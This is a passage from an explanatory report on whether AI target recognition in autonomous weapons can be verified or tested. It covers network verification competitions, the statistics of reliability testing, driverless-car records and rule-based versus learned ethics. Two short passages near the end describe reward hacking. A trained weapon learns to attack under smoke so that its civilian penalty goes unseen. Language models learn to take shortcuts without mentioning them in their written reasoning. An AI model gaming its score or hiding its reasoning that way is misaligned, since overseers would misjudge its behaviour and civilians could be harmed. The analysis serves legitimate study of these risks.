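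The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. But almost a third of these problems involved very small sentence classifiers, so the results for individual tasks are more informative. The table shows the winner's results on five of them.

| Task | Parameters in each network | Input numbers | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
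| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small pictures of 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small pictures, transformer networks | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Full-size photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Given the last row, the National Academies' 2025 view that these methods do not scale to large, deep networks is partly out of date. But there were only 18 VGG-16 problems, and some allowed only one pixel to change. Small networks can also be hard to verify. The transformers are tiny by comparison, but their arithmetic is more complicated than ReLU, and the winner left 77 of their 200 problems unsolved.

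The traffic-sign networks show the risk of relying on test accuracy. Two of the three recognised more than 95% of German test signs, but no tool could prove robustness in any of the 45 test problems, and the winning tool found counterexamples in 36.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the results so far are too weak for a weapon. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small pictures into ten kinds of object. One network, trained to withstand changes of 2/255 of the full range, labelled 83.5% of test pictures correctly, and the verifier could prove that 66.0% were both correct and robust. For changes of 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%.

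Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. On the transformer problems, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, compared with the winner's 123. But the task's designers had removed most of the pictures with known counterexamples, so a faulty tool that always output "proved" could have got the same score.

Even a correct proof may not fully apply to the software in a weapon. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, which can change the answer in borderline cases. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing network verifiers therefore cannot rule out faults in the software that runs. Its own test cases account for rounding, but they use networks of up to 170,000 parameters, far fewer than VGG-16 has.

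### Why control is easier than target recognition

In ACAS Xu, each input is a measurement with a clear meaning. An engineer can describe "a nearby aircraft straight ahead" as ranges of distances and angles, which form the set X. The same approach works for other kinds of control. One task in VNN-COMP 2026 concerned the stability of a learned controller for a simplified drone with six input numbers. The winner solved all 80 problems, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for 12. These proofs rely on a model of how the drone moves, which was another small network. Engineers could try to verify a munition's learned autopilot in a similar way, for example by proving that it never commands too steep a turn within a stated range of speeds and heights.

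For target recognition, the set would have to be something like "every image of a civilian", which, as with ambulances, nobody can specify completely. Civilians can stand, lie down or be half hidden behind a wall, and almost any pixel can have almost any value, so no list of pixel ranges describes these images. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) deliberately calls what verifiers check "properties" rather than "specifications". The distinction matters because a classifier can have the property of local robustness and still fail to recognise civilians.

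Suppose a team proves local robustness at each of 10,000 photographs of civilians. The proofs cover 10,000 very small sets of pictures. If the drone moves slightly, many pixels are likely to change by far more than 1/255, and the next picture will fall outside all of these sets. Some researchers verify robustness to camera movements directly, but only for tiny movements. In one VNN-COMP task, the movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 of a degree, and the winner proved that the label stayed the same in 93 of 100 problems.

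A more promising idea is to use an image generator to describe pictures with fewer numbers. In another task, a generator receives the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws the scene. A second network then estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs, so it can check whole ranges of scenes. The winner solved 20 of the 21 problems, with eight proofs and 12 counterexamples.

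A team could try this with a generator that draws civilians. A proof would then cover every picture the generator can produce from the chosen range of inputs. But the generator also learns from examples, and it may never draw a farmer carrying a long pipe on his shoulder. The team would still have to test whether the generated pictures cover the civilians the weapon will encounter.

### What better provers could add

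An optimist could reply that provers are improving quickly, especially now that AI helps build and run them. Vibecheck, which came second in VNN-COMP 2026, solved only 56 fewer main-track problems than the winner. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. AI can also verify conventional software. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, Google DeepMind took four weeks in 2026 to verify parts of Signal, a protocol that encrypts messages, using AI agents. The agents also found the known flaws in older versions.

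Better provers could close part of the gap by solving problems on which current provers run out of time, handling larger networks and accounting for rounding. They could also produce proofs that a separate program can check, which the VNN-COMP organisers hope to require eventually. One practical obstacle is network size. Daggitt (2026) warns that merely writing down a network with tens of millions of parameters may crash a general-purpose prover such as Lean. But this looks like an engineering problem that people or AI could solve.

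However, no prover can prove a false statement. For the traffic-sign networks, a better prover would mostly find more counterexamples, and the developers would still have to build better networks.

A better prover does not supply the missing description of a civilian either. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone must write formal specifications of how a program should behave before AI can verify it. For Signal, researchers wrote these specifications with the help of AI models, and human experts reviewed each one, according to a Punjabi-language report by ETV Bharat (2026). They could do this because the secrecy of a message can be defined mathematically.

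AI could also draft a definition of "civilian", but to apply it to pixels, the verifier would need a program that decides which images show civilians, which would be another image classifier. A proof could show that the two classifiers agree, but both might be wrong about the same person. Proof is therefore most useful for the parts of a weapon that work with measured quantities, including simple monitors for the learned parts. Engineers still have to rely mainly on testing for target recognition.

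## How much testing would show that a weapon is reliable

Engineers can calculate how many tests they need to claim a given level of reliability. The calculation uses only the number of successes and failures, regardless of how the weapon works internally, so it applies to a trained classifier as well as to hand-written code.

### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose an army wants its loitering munition to attack a wrong object in fewer than one mission in 1,000. Let p be the true failure rate, the chance that any one mission includes such an attack. If the missions are independent, the chance of n missions in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A munition that fails exactly once in 1,000 missions has a 90% chance of getting through 100 test missions cleanly, so 100 clean missions prove very little. Testers need a run so long that a weapon this bad would rarely complete it. At the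 usual standard of 95% confidence, "rarely" means 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p.

The shortcut works because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

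The 95% means that a weapon with a failure rate of p or worse would pass the test at most one time in 20, not that there is a 95% chance that this particular weapon's failure rate is below p.

One failure in 2,995 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. To restore the 1 in 1,000 bound, the testers need 4,742 trials in total with no second failure. They also have to choose the number of trials in advance. If they plan for 2,995 trials but extend the test to 4,742 when one failure occurs, a weapon with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 missions will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

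The amount of testing needed also depends on what counts as a trial. If the munition examines 100 objects on each mission, one bad mission in 1,000 corresponds to about one mistake per 100,000 objects. Showing that the classifier is that reliable would take about 300,000 test objects without a mistake.

### When the count is valid

The formula assumes independent trials, but neighbouring video frames are not independent. They show almost the same picture, so a classifier that gets one right will probably get the next one right too. Suppose ten test flights produce 10,000 frames and the classifier makes no errors. Counting each frame as a trial seems to put the error rate below 3 in 10,000, but counting each flight as a trial shows only that the classifier fails on fewer than 26% of flights.

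The trials must also resemble the conditions of use, with each kind of situation about as common in the test as in the field. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) stresses that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that engineers had no way to predict it in one environment from tests in another. Distribution shift can therefore invalidate a test result, whether it arises without enemy involvement or an enemy causes it on purpose.

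Suppose the classifier mistakes a farm trailer loaded with long pipes for a howitzer, and one in 10,000 objects near the test range is such a trailer. A test on 2,995 objects has a 74% chance of including no such trailers. The enemy then notices that munitions dive at pipe trailers and parks dozens of them around its guns, until one object in ten is a pipe trailer. The failure rate from this mistake is now a thousand times higher, though the weapon is unchanged. More testing before the war would only have given a more precise estimate of the old rate.

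Finally, the system must stay the same throughout the test and afterwards. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a repair was to run the software for a long time without a failure. For a classifier, each retraining is a repair, so strictly the count of clean trials restarts at zero. If an army retrains monthly and can run 420 trials between retrainings, 420 clean trials rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 140. Results for the previous version are still some evidence, because retraining usually leaves much of a network's behaviour intact. But testers would need to know how similar the two versions are, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity even for ordinary software.

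### The infeasibility results

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied this reasoning to aircraft control software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets it fails on average once in ten billion hours, so waiting for a single failure would take more than 1.1 million years with one test unit and 114 years with 10,000 units.

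Developers can fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement, but this may still take too long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on six programs. In one, the chance of failure on each input had fallen from 98% to less than 0.1% as testers removed faults. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear.

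Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so versions written separately tend to fail on the same ones. Three separately trained classifiers could likewise all misclassify a snow-covered ambulance.

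Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean record is worth to someone with no other evidence. If software has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 without one and only a 9% chance of another 10,000. Gains in reliability also take more and more testing. In tests of one command and control system, the total running time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

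Engineers have largely accepted that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The safety standard IEC 61508 recommends such testing for critical software but includes this caveat, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

These results concern extreme requirements, and a munition may not need to be as reliable as an airliner's controls. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the sophisticated technology that protects crews from the enemy also makes faults harder to avoid. Testing can support a claim of one failure in 1,000 missions, but a claim of one in a million would take 1,000 times as many trials.

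### What driverless cars show

Driverless cars are the best-documented attempt to show that learned components are safe by using them. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to these cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

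That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. If the cars' death rate were close to that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a 5-billion-mile test would have only an even chance of showing that they were safer.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (Young, 2020) gives much lower estimates, of only millions of miles, for California, China and the United States as a whole. A few million miles without a death would not satisfy the formula above, since American drivers average about 90 million miles per death. The estimates must therefore rest on more than a count of miles without a fatal crash.

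A larger fleet accumulates test miles faster. The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's best case. Its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. Over the whole distance, that is about 180 crashes instead of 1,020, or 82% fewer. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less frequent. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the IIHS, an insurers' institute, independently studied 50 million of the earlier miles and found 68% fewer crashes than for human drivers, although the rate in Austin was 4% higher.

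This is strong evidence, especially for events that human drivers cause often. Clubic reports that Waymo still hasn't driven enough miles to give a separate figure for fatal crashes. The shortage of miles is clearest in a single city such as Atlanta, where Waymo's cars had driven 5.4 million miles by its previous update. Waymo estimated that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 serious or fatal crashes over that distance. A fleet only as safe as that driver would have had a 30% chance of no such crashes.

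The assumptions behind the count matter here too. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer argues that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from older miles because Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing. Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three entered a closed construction zone and another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but the cars' good record on city streets had not shown that they could handle freeway roadworks.

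### What a weapon programme can collect

Waymo added 50 million miles in one quarter by carrying paying passengers, but every trial of a munition needs a test range, targets and a crew. Testers can reuse a munition by flying it without a warhead and recording what it would have attacked. A range that managed 20 such flights a day, 250 days a year, would complete 2,995 flights in about seven months, but three million would take about 600 years.

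An army at war might launch thousands of munitions a month, which would at least test them in realistic conditions, but it might not be able to find out what they hit. A strike behind enemy lines destroys the munition, and nobody may be able to reach the target to identify it, whereas Waymo has the car, its recordings and often a police report after a crash. Waymo also compares its cars' crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes, and an army would need similar records of soldiers' mistakes.

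Waymo calls its crash data a retrospective validation and uses a separate safety case to decide whether its cars are ready. A military that wants evidence before a weapon's first use cannot draw on a service record like Waymo's hundreds of millions of miles.

The small collections of military images cannot support strong claims either. In the 2025 study by van Woerden and colleagues, about 34 pictures of each vehicle type remained after training. Even if a classifier labelled all 34 correctly, testers could conclude only that its error rate on that type was below about 8.4%. The 3,316 frames that Liezenga and colleagues used could show an error rate below 1 in 1,100 only if the frames were independent and the detector made no mistakes.

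### A 99% classifier that is wrong half the time

Commanders can know a classifier's accuracy precisely and still misjudge how many of the weapon's chosen targets will be wrong. Suppose a munition surveys 10,000 objects, of which 100 are lawful targets, and its classifier is right 99% of the time on both the targets and the other objects. On average, it will identify 99 of the lawful targets correctly and mistake 99 of the other 9,900 objects for targets, so half of its chosen targets will be wrong.

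If a weapon correctly flags 99 of 100 lawful targets and wrongly flags 1% of 9,900 other objects, it makes 99 correct flags and 99 wrong ones. Half of the 198 objects it flags are therefore not lawful targets.

The result depends heavily on how common targets are, which statisticians call the base rate. The same classifier gives very different results in different places:

| Lawful targets among 10,000 objects | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
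|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 90 | 8% |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 100 | 91% |

The top row could be a laboratory test set with equal numbers of tanks and civilian vehicles, where only 1% of flags are wrong. The bottom row could be a town with a few armoured vehicles hidden among thousands of cars. If an operator reviews every flag, the 99 mistakes in the third row create a lot of work and some risk that the operator gets tired and approves one. An autonomous weapon could attack all 99 wrongly flagged vehicles unless something else stops it.

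For only about 1% of the flags in that row to be wrong, the classifier could make just one mistake on the 9,900 non-targets. By the formula, testers would have to run it on nearly 30,000 independent non-targets without a mistake to show an error rate that low. A second look at each flagged object would cut 99 wrong flags to about one if its errors were independent of the first look's, but a trailer that looks like a howitzer in one frame will probably still look like one in the next. A different sensor is more likely to help, though testers would have to measure how often both sensors are wrong about the same object.

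### Getting more from each trial

A random sample mostly contains ordinary situations. In a designed experiment, testers choose the conditions to find out which ones matter. For example, they might vary the vehicle type and the weather (four settings each) along with the height, time of day and ground cover (three each). There are 432 combinations, but 16 well-chosen trials can include every pair of settings at least once. If the classifier fails whenever snow occurs with low light, at least one of the 16 will reveal it, though they may miss a failure that requires a combination of three particular settings.

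The snow test by van Woerden and colleagues is a simple military example, because it varied the amount of artificial snow and kept the vehicles the same. On a random sample with one snowy picture in 50, the retrained classifier's overall accuracy would have been about 87%, barely below its 88% on clear pictures, and testers could easily have missed the problem with snow.

The National Academies recommend dividing the stated conditions a system is designed for (its operating domain) into scenarios and measuring the error rate in each. This prevents good results in common scenarios from masking bad ones in rare scenarios, but it requires many more trials. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in each of 50 scenarios takes almost 150,000 failure-free trials.

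Testers can also search for failures directly. They start from a scene the classifier gets right, change the angle, light or background slightly, and keep the changes that bring it closer to a mistake. The National Academies note that optimisation software can design attacks on a network automatically in this way. This search can find in hours a mistake that random trials would take years to hit, and developers can then try to correct it.

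Testers who search for failures deliberately choose difficult conditions, so they need to know how common those conditions are to estimate the overall failure rate. For example, if the classifier fails in 20% of trials with pipe trailers, and one object in 10,000 is a pipe trailer, these failures add 2 in 100,000 to the overall rate. Several hundred trials could establish the 20% fairly well, but the frequency of pipe trailers has to be estimated from other data, and the enemy can change it.

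Evidence from before the test, such as the record of an earlier version, can reduce the number of trials needed. In one form of Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, it counts as extra hours of failure-free running. A team that wants an even chance of a million hours without a failure, but can test for only 1,000, needs prior evidence equivalent to the other 999,000. A developer's reputation is much weaker evidence. If ten earlier products from the same process all met their target and nothing else is known, the next one has an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, of meeting its target.

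### Simulation and its validation

Simulation is the most direct way to overcome the shortage of trials. If a computer needs ten seconds to simulate one attack, 1,000 computers can simulate three million in under nine hours. The simulations can include burning villages, crowds and other scenes that no test range could safely stage. However, they show how the software behaves in the simulator, so testers need separate evidence that the simulator predicts what would happen in a real attack.

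They can validate a simulator by comparing it with real flights:

1. They fly the munition without a warhead and record its position, the weather and every object below it.
2. They recreate each flight in the simulator and run the same classifier on the simulated images.
3. They check whether the classifier makes the same mistakes in both.
4. They repeat the comparison on flights that nobody used to build or adjust the simulator.

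The simulated images have to cause the same errors as the real ones, even if they do not look real to a person. This is harder to check than whether they look real. Suppose the classifier fails on ten of 200 real flights and on ten of the 200 simulated copies. If the failures occur on different flights, the simulator does not help find where the weapon will fail, even though the failure rates match.

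If developers train and test a classifier on images from the same simulator, it may pass because it has learned quirks of the simulated images. Haugh and colleagues argued in 2018 that training data needs the same formal verification, validation and accreditation (official acceptance for a particular use) as simulations.

Validation also has a sample size. Let d be the share of missions in which the real weapon fails but its simulated copy succeeds. Then

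real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + d.

Three million simulated missions without a failure show that the first term is below one in a million. But to show that d is below 1 in 1,000, the testers need 2,995 real flights without such a disagreement. The bound on the real failure rate is then 0.001001, about the same as 2,995 real flights without a failure would have shown with no simulator. The simulator does let the testers count a flight on which the weapon failed, if the simulated copy failed too.

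Simulation is therefore more useful for deciding which real flights to make. A team that can make a few thousand real flights can first simulate millions of missions to find the combinations of height, light and vehicle in which the classifier comes closest to a mistake. It can then fly some of those combinations, along with a random sample of ordinary missions. The difficult flights can expose errors in the classifier or the simulator, and the random sample provides the estimate of the failure rate.

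## Rules written in advance or behaviour learned from experience

Designers cannot remove the limits on proof and testing, but they can decide how much of a weapon's behaviour to leave to training. They can write rules for the weapon, let it learn from experience, or combine the two. Researchers were already comparing these options for machines in general when the US Navy paid for a study of armed robots.

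### From artificial morality to military robots

The comparison began in machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave acceptably towards people. *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) divided the methods into top-down approaches, which apply written principles, bottom-up approaches, which learn from examples or feedback, and hybrids of the two. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) calls this the most influential scheme in the field and uses it. *Moral Machines* (Wallach and Allen, 2009) presents the choice as one for engineers, who have to decide what part ethical theory should play in the software that controls an autonomous machine.

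Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) applied the scheme to weapons in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research written with advice from Allen and Wallach. Their goal was for the robot to commit fewer unlawful acts than human soldiers, not to make the right choice every time. They thought this was a low standard to meet.

### Two meanings of "top-down"

In ethics, "top-down" means applying a general principle to particular cases, while in engineering it means breaking a task into smaller tasks until each is simple enough to build. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017) notes that the engineering method works best when the designers fully understand the problem and can specify it formally.

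A design can be top-down in how it divides a task without being top-down in its ethics. An engineer could split "destroy the tank" into finding, tracking and steering, then train a neural network for each. The resulting system would contain no ethical rule and would learn most of its behaviour. Lin and colleagues combine the two senses. Their top-down designer starts from an ethical theory, works out what it requires a computer to do and then builds the parts. Whether explicit rules govern the behaviour matters more for verification than how the engineers divide up the work.

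Neither meaning settles which of the weapon's functions are learned. A weapon has to perceive what is in front of it and then decide whether to attack, and designers can write or train each function separately:

| | Written decision to attack | Learned decision to attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Written perception** | A drone compares radar signals with a stored list and attacks any match inside a set area | A program receives exact positions from a simulator and learns when to fire |
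| **Learned perception** | A trained classifier labels vehicles, and a fixed rule allows attacks only on tanks | One network turns camera images directly into steering and firing commands |

Most of the debate in machine ethics is about how machines should make decisions, whereas the learned components in today's weapons are mostly used for perception. Written rules of attack are therefore compatible with a trained classifier, and the weapon in the bottom left of the table has both.

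### Where written rules fall short

Before anyone uses the weapon, people can read a written rule, argue about it and check whether the software follows it. Lin and colleagues accept these advantages and add that a general principle can cover countless cases. But they find that such principles tend to be either too vague to apply or too rigid for new circumstances.

One of their examples is the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey humans unless this would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless this would break either of the others. No lethal weapon could obey the first law, but the stories show how sensible rules can go wrong. Two people may give a robot contradictory orders, or it may be able to protect one person only by harming another. It may also unknowingly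 serve someone contaminated water.

Fixing a flaw in one rule can create another. If the law forbids only harm that the robot knows about, a criminal can divide a bombing among several robots. One places the dynamite, another attaches the cord and another lights it, and none has enough information to recognise the crime. If the designers instead delete the duty to prevent harm, a robot could start an automatic firing sequence and let it continue as a civilian walks into the line of fire.

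Real rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force, have similar problems. Soldiers must limit civilian harm, but Lin and colleagues ask whether they may kill one high-ranking enemy if five civilians will die too. A program may need an exact limit on civilian deaths, which the rules do not give. Officers also know that their rules cannot cover every situation, so they leave the rest to the soldier's judgement. Even a clear rule works only if the robot recognises when it applies. A robot ordered to protect wounded soldiers could mistake a surgeon holding a knife over one for an attacker.

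Two good rules that are normally compatible can conflict in some circumstances. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023) gives the example of a drone that can intercept only one of two missiles, one heading for a hospital and the other for a building that houses the country's defences. The drone cannot follow both a rule to protect lives and a rule to protect the arsenal. Designers can rank the rules in advance if they foresee which ones may conflict.

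Another option is to replace the list of rules with a single instruction to choose the action with the best overall consequences. Lin and colleagues reject this because nobody can forecast all the consequences of an attack, and a robot that tried might not finish calculating in time. The instruction could also justify killing an innocent person to prevent a riot.

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) describes a choice that no program can always get right, even with complete information. A suspected saboteur has written the software for a railway switch and hands over all her code. A robot must detain her if the code could ever send a train towards workers on the track, and otherwise release her. Suppose the robot had a checking program that was always right. The saboteur could write software that runs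 this checker on its own code, sends the train towards the workers if the answer is "safe" and keeps it away if the answer is "dangerous". Either answer would be wrong, so no such checker can exist.

The proof is sound, but it is not a reason to prefer learning, because a trained network is also a computer program and has the same limit. A weapon can also avoid the problem by holding its fire whenever it fails to establish that an attack is allowed. The railway robot cannot do the same, because it must release an innocent engineer.

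### Learning from examples and rewards

In bottom-up design, programmers don't have to write out every rule. Lin and colleagues trace the approach to three sources: the engineering practice of adjusting a system until it performs well, evolution, and the way children learn. On the evolutionary model, engineers would test a group of programs, keep the best-behaved ones and combine them to make the next generation. They would still need a way to measure good behaviour, because the slogan "survival of the most moral" doesn't specify one.

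According to the report, a trained system can respond to changing conditions and to details that no rule mentions, but it works best with one clear goal, while a soldier has several. In a novel situation, a trained robot can rely only on what it has learned from experience, and if that is insufficient it will probably perform badly. A trained network also gives no explanation for its actions. Lin and colleagues considered the learning methods of 2008 too rudimentary for anything like a moral education. Learning methods have improved enormously since then, but the objections about novel situations and missing explanations still apply.

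In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams built programs to fly a simulated F-16 fighter in close combat using only its gun. The simulator supplied the positions and movements of both aircraft, so the programs did not have to recognise anything in a picture. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, used reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. By Heron's count, its program had the equivalent of at least 12 years of flying experience. It then beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five fights to none. Learned pilots did not fly real aircraft until some time later.

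Heron's program often fired while the two aircraft were flying almost straight at each other. US Air Force training rules forbid these head-on gun attacks because the aircraft could collide. Pope and colleagues (2021), whose program for Lockheed Martin came second, explain the scoring in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat*. To damage an opponent, a program had to keep the opposing aircraft inside a narrow cone ahead of its own nose, 500 to 3,000 feet away. The direction of the attack did not matter, so a head-on shot could count as much as one from behind.

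The tactic was acceptable in the contest because the training rule was not part of the score. It might even be reasonable in war, where the enemy is a greater danger than a collision. But a program is not trained to respect a limit that the score leaves out, even one that every human pilot knows. Engineers use the term "reward misspecification" for such a mismatch between the score and what people want.

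A munition's designers would have to put their own limits into numbers. Suppose they award 10 points for destroying a tank and deduct 100 for destroying a civilian vehicle. If p is the probability that a vehicle is a tank, attacking it will raise the average score when

10p − 100(1 − p) > 0, or p > 10/11.

A program that learned this score perfectly would attack whenever it was more than about 91% sure. By choosing these points, the designers accepted up to about a 9% risk of killing civilians, though they may never have discussed it. Lin and colleagues raise the question of how much civilian harm a target is worth when they discuss rules. Designers of a learning system answer the same question through the scoring, where commanders and lawyers are less likely to notice it.

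The program may also find ways to score well that the designers did not intend. If the simulator deducts points only for civilian losses that its virtual camera can see, the program may learn to attack under smoke. Penalising such shortcuts can also go wrong. Some language models, for example, write out their reasoning before they answer. If developers penalise a model whenever this reasoning mentions a shortcut, it may learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would then wrongly think that it was taking fewer shortcuts. Developers would face the same difficulty with any system, including a weapon, that they train on an imperfect measure of what they want.

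Developers can also score a program on how closely it matches human behaviour. Chaput and colleagues describe a method by Wu and Lin that rewards a program both for completing its task and for acting as an average person would. This might have discouraged the head-on attacks, since pilots avoid them in training. But Chaput and colleagues point out that people also drive too fast and act out of spite or jealousy. Records of soldiers' behaviour would likewise include the unlawful acts that military robots are supposed to reduce.

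### Why the naval report prefers a hybrid

Lin and colleagues conclude that an armed robot needs both rules and learning, because that is how people acquire moral judgement. They say humans inherit some basic rules, which leave most of their behaviour open, and learn the rest from teaching and from other people. Colin Allen made a similar point in an interview published by the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010). He said people can ask some questions before they shoot but must return to others afterwards, so that they respond better next time. He also thought machines that combined both kinds of questioning in such a sophisticated way were a long way off. In a weapon, learning from the later questions would mean retraining, which brings back the problem of verifying each new version.

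In the naval report, Lin and colleagues suggest that virtue ethics could combine top-down and bottom-up design. Under virtue ethics, people judge an action by the character it reveals and ask what a person with the right habits would do. Lin and colleagues give several reasons why this suits a soldier. Virtues depend on a person's role, so good eyesight can be a virtue in a rifleman. A soldier also has to be fierce towards enemies and kind towards comrades, which rules out a robot that is friendly to everyone. And people acquire virtues by practice, much as a neural network learns its responses from many examples. Designers could train the robot's habits bottom-up, then use a written list of virtues to evaluate and explain its actions.

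Virtue ethics offers an attractive description of a good soldier, but it is a poor specification for a machine. A tester can check whether a robot fired at a marked vehicle, but not whether it was courageous or merciful. Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that actions alone cannot establish a virtue, because the reasons behind them matter. A trained network does not supply those reasons. None of the systems in their survey relied on virtue ethics alone.

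Lin and colleagues recognise that a virtuous robot is a distant prospect. They propose that, in the meantime, a robot's "virtuous character" should consist mainly of obeying the laws of war and the rules of engagement for its mission. This is practical because states have already written the laws down and programmers do not have to settle which moral theory is correct. They would also let the robot enter only situations that its limited character can handle, which amounts to restricting its operating domain.

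The substitute has the same difficulties as other rules, including the lack of a number for acceptable civilian deaths. It also depends on perception, because the robot must sort people into the right legal categories. Lin and colleagues write that programming a robot to obey these laws otherwise poses no special problem, but the ambulance example showed that this sorting is much of the difficulty.

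Two proposals aim to make it easier to tell lawful targets from civilians. John Canning, a naval engineer, proposed that robots should target only weapons, giving the people who carry them a chance to drop them. The roboticist Noel Sharkey objected that a robot might mistake a child's ice cream cone for a gun. He suggested using robots only in areas of heavy fighting, where commanders can presume that civilians have fled. If that presumption is true, a higher proportion of the people there would be lawful targets, and a much smaller share of those the robot flags would be flagged wrongly. Civilians too old or ill to leave would be in more danger.

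### What each design lets a verifier show

Written rules allow a kind of proof very different from the network proofs described earlier. The verifier checks the program that chooses between actions, and can often cover every case. *Specifying Agent Ethics* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes two kinds of property to prove: that the software applies its ethical theory correctly, and that the rules produce the right action in particular scenarios.

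One of their experiments illustrates the first kind. A robot shares a space with a person who may walk towards something dangerous. A planning module suggests places where the robot could intervene, and a governor program ranks the suggestions by Asimov's laws. Under each law, one suggestion may be better than another, worse or equally good, so two suggestions and three laws give 3³ = 27 combinations. A model checker ran the governor on all possible rankings of two or three suggestions. It proved, for example, that the governor chose an action that broke the third law only if every alternative broke the first or second.

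The proof covers the ranking of the suggestions but not the choice of Asimov's laws. Dennis and Fisher show how much the choice of rules matters with the example of a smart home that would not evacuate its occupants. They programmed the house with the doctrine of double effect, which Lin and colleagues describe as central to the laws of war. The doctrine can permit an action with a bad side effect, such as civilian deaths in an attack on a military base, but only if the good results outweigh the bad and the bad effect is not a means to the good one.

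In the simplified version, the house assigned +10 to people being safe and −1 to the lights being on, because lights use electricity. One night there is a fire:

1. People can leave only if they can see, and they can see only if the lights are on.
2. Turning on the lights and evacuating would give 10 − 1 = 9, so the good outweighs the bad.
3. But the lights being on counts as a bad effect, and it is the means by which people reach safety.
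4. The doctrine forbids using a bad effect as a means, so the house does not evacuate.

The software applied the doctrine correctly, so a proof that it did would have succeeded, and people who read the rules and numbers might well have approved them. A daytime test would also have missed the mistake, because by day the house could have evacuated everyone without the lights. Checking the plain requirement "always evacuate if there is a fire" exposes it. Dennis and Fisher at first disagreed with their co-authors about how to repair the model. They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a later result of turning on the lights rather than a means of escape.

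A weapon's developers could check their rules in the same way. They could prove that no combination of inputs lets the weapon attack outside its permitted area, or that no two rules give contradictory orders. They would also have to write scenarios where they already know the right answer and check that the rules produce it.

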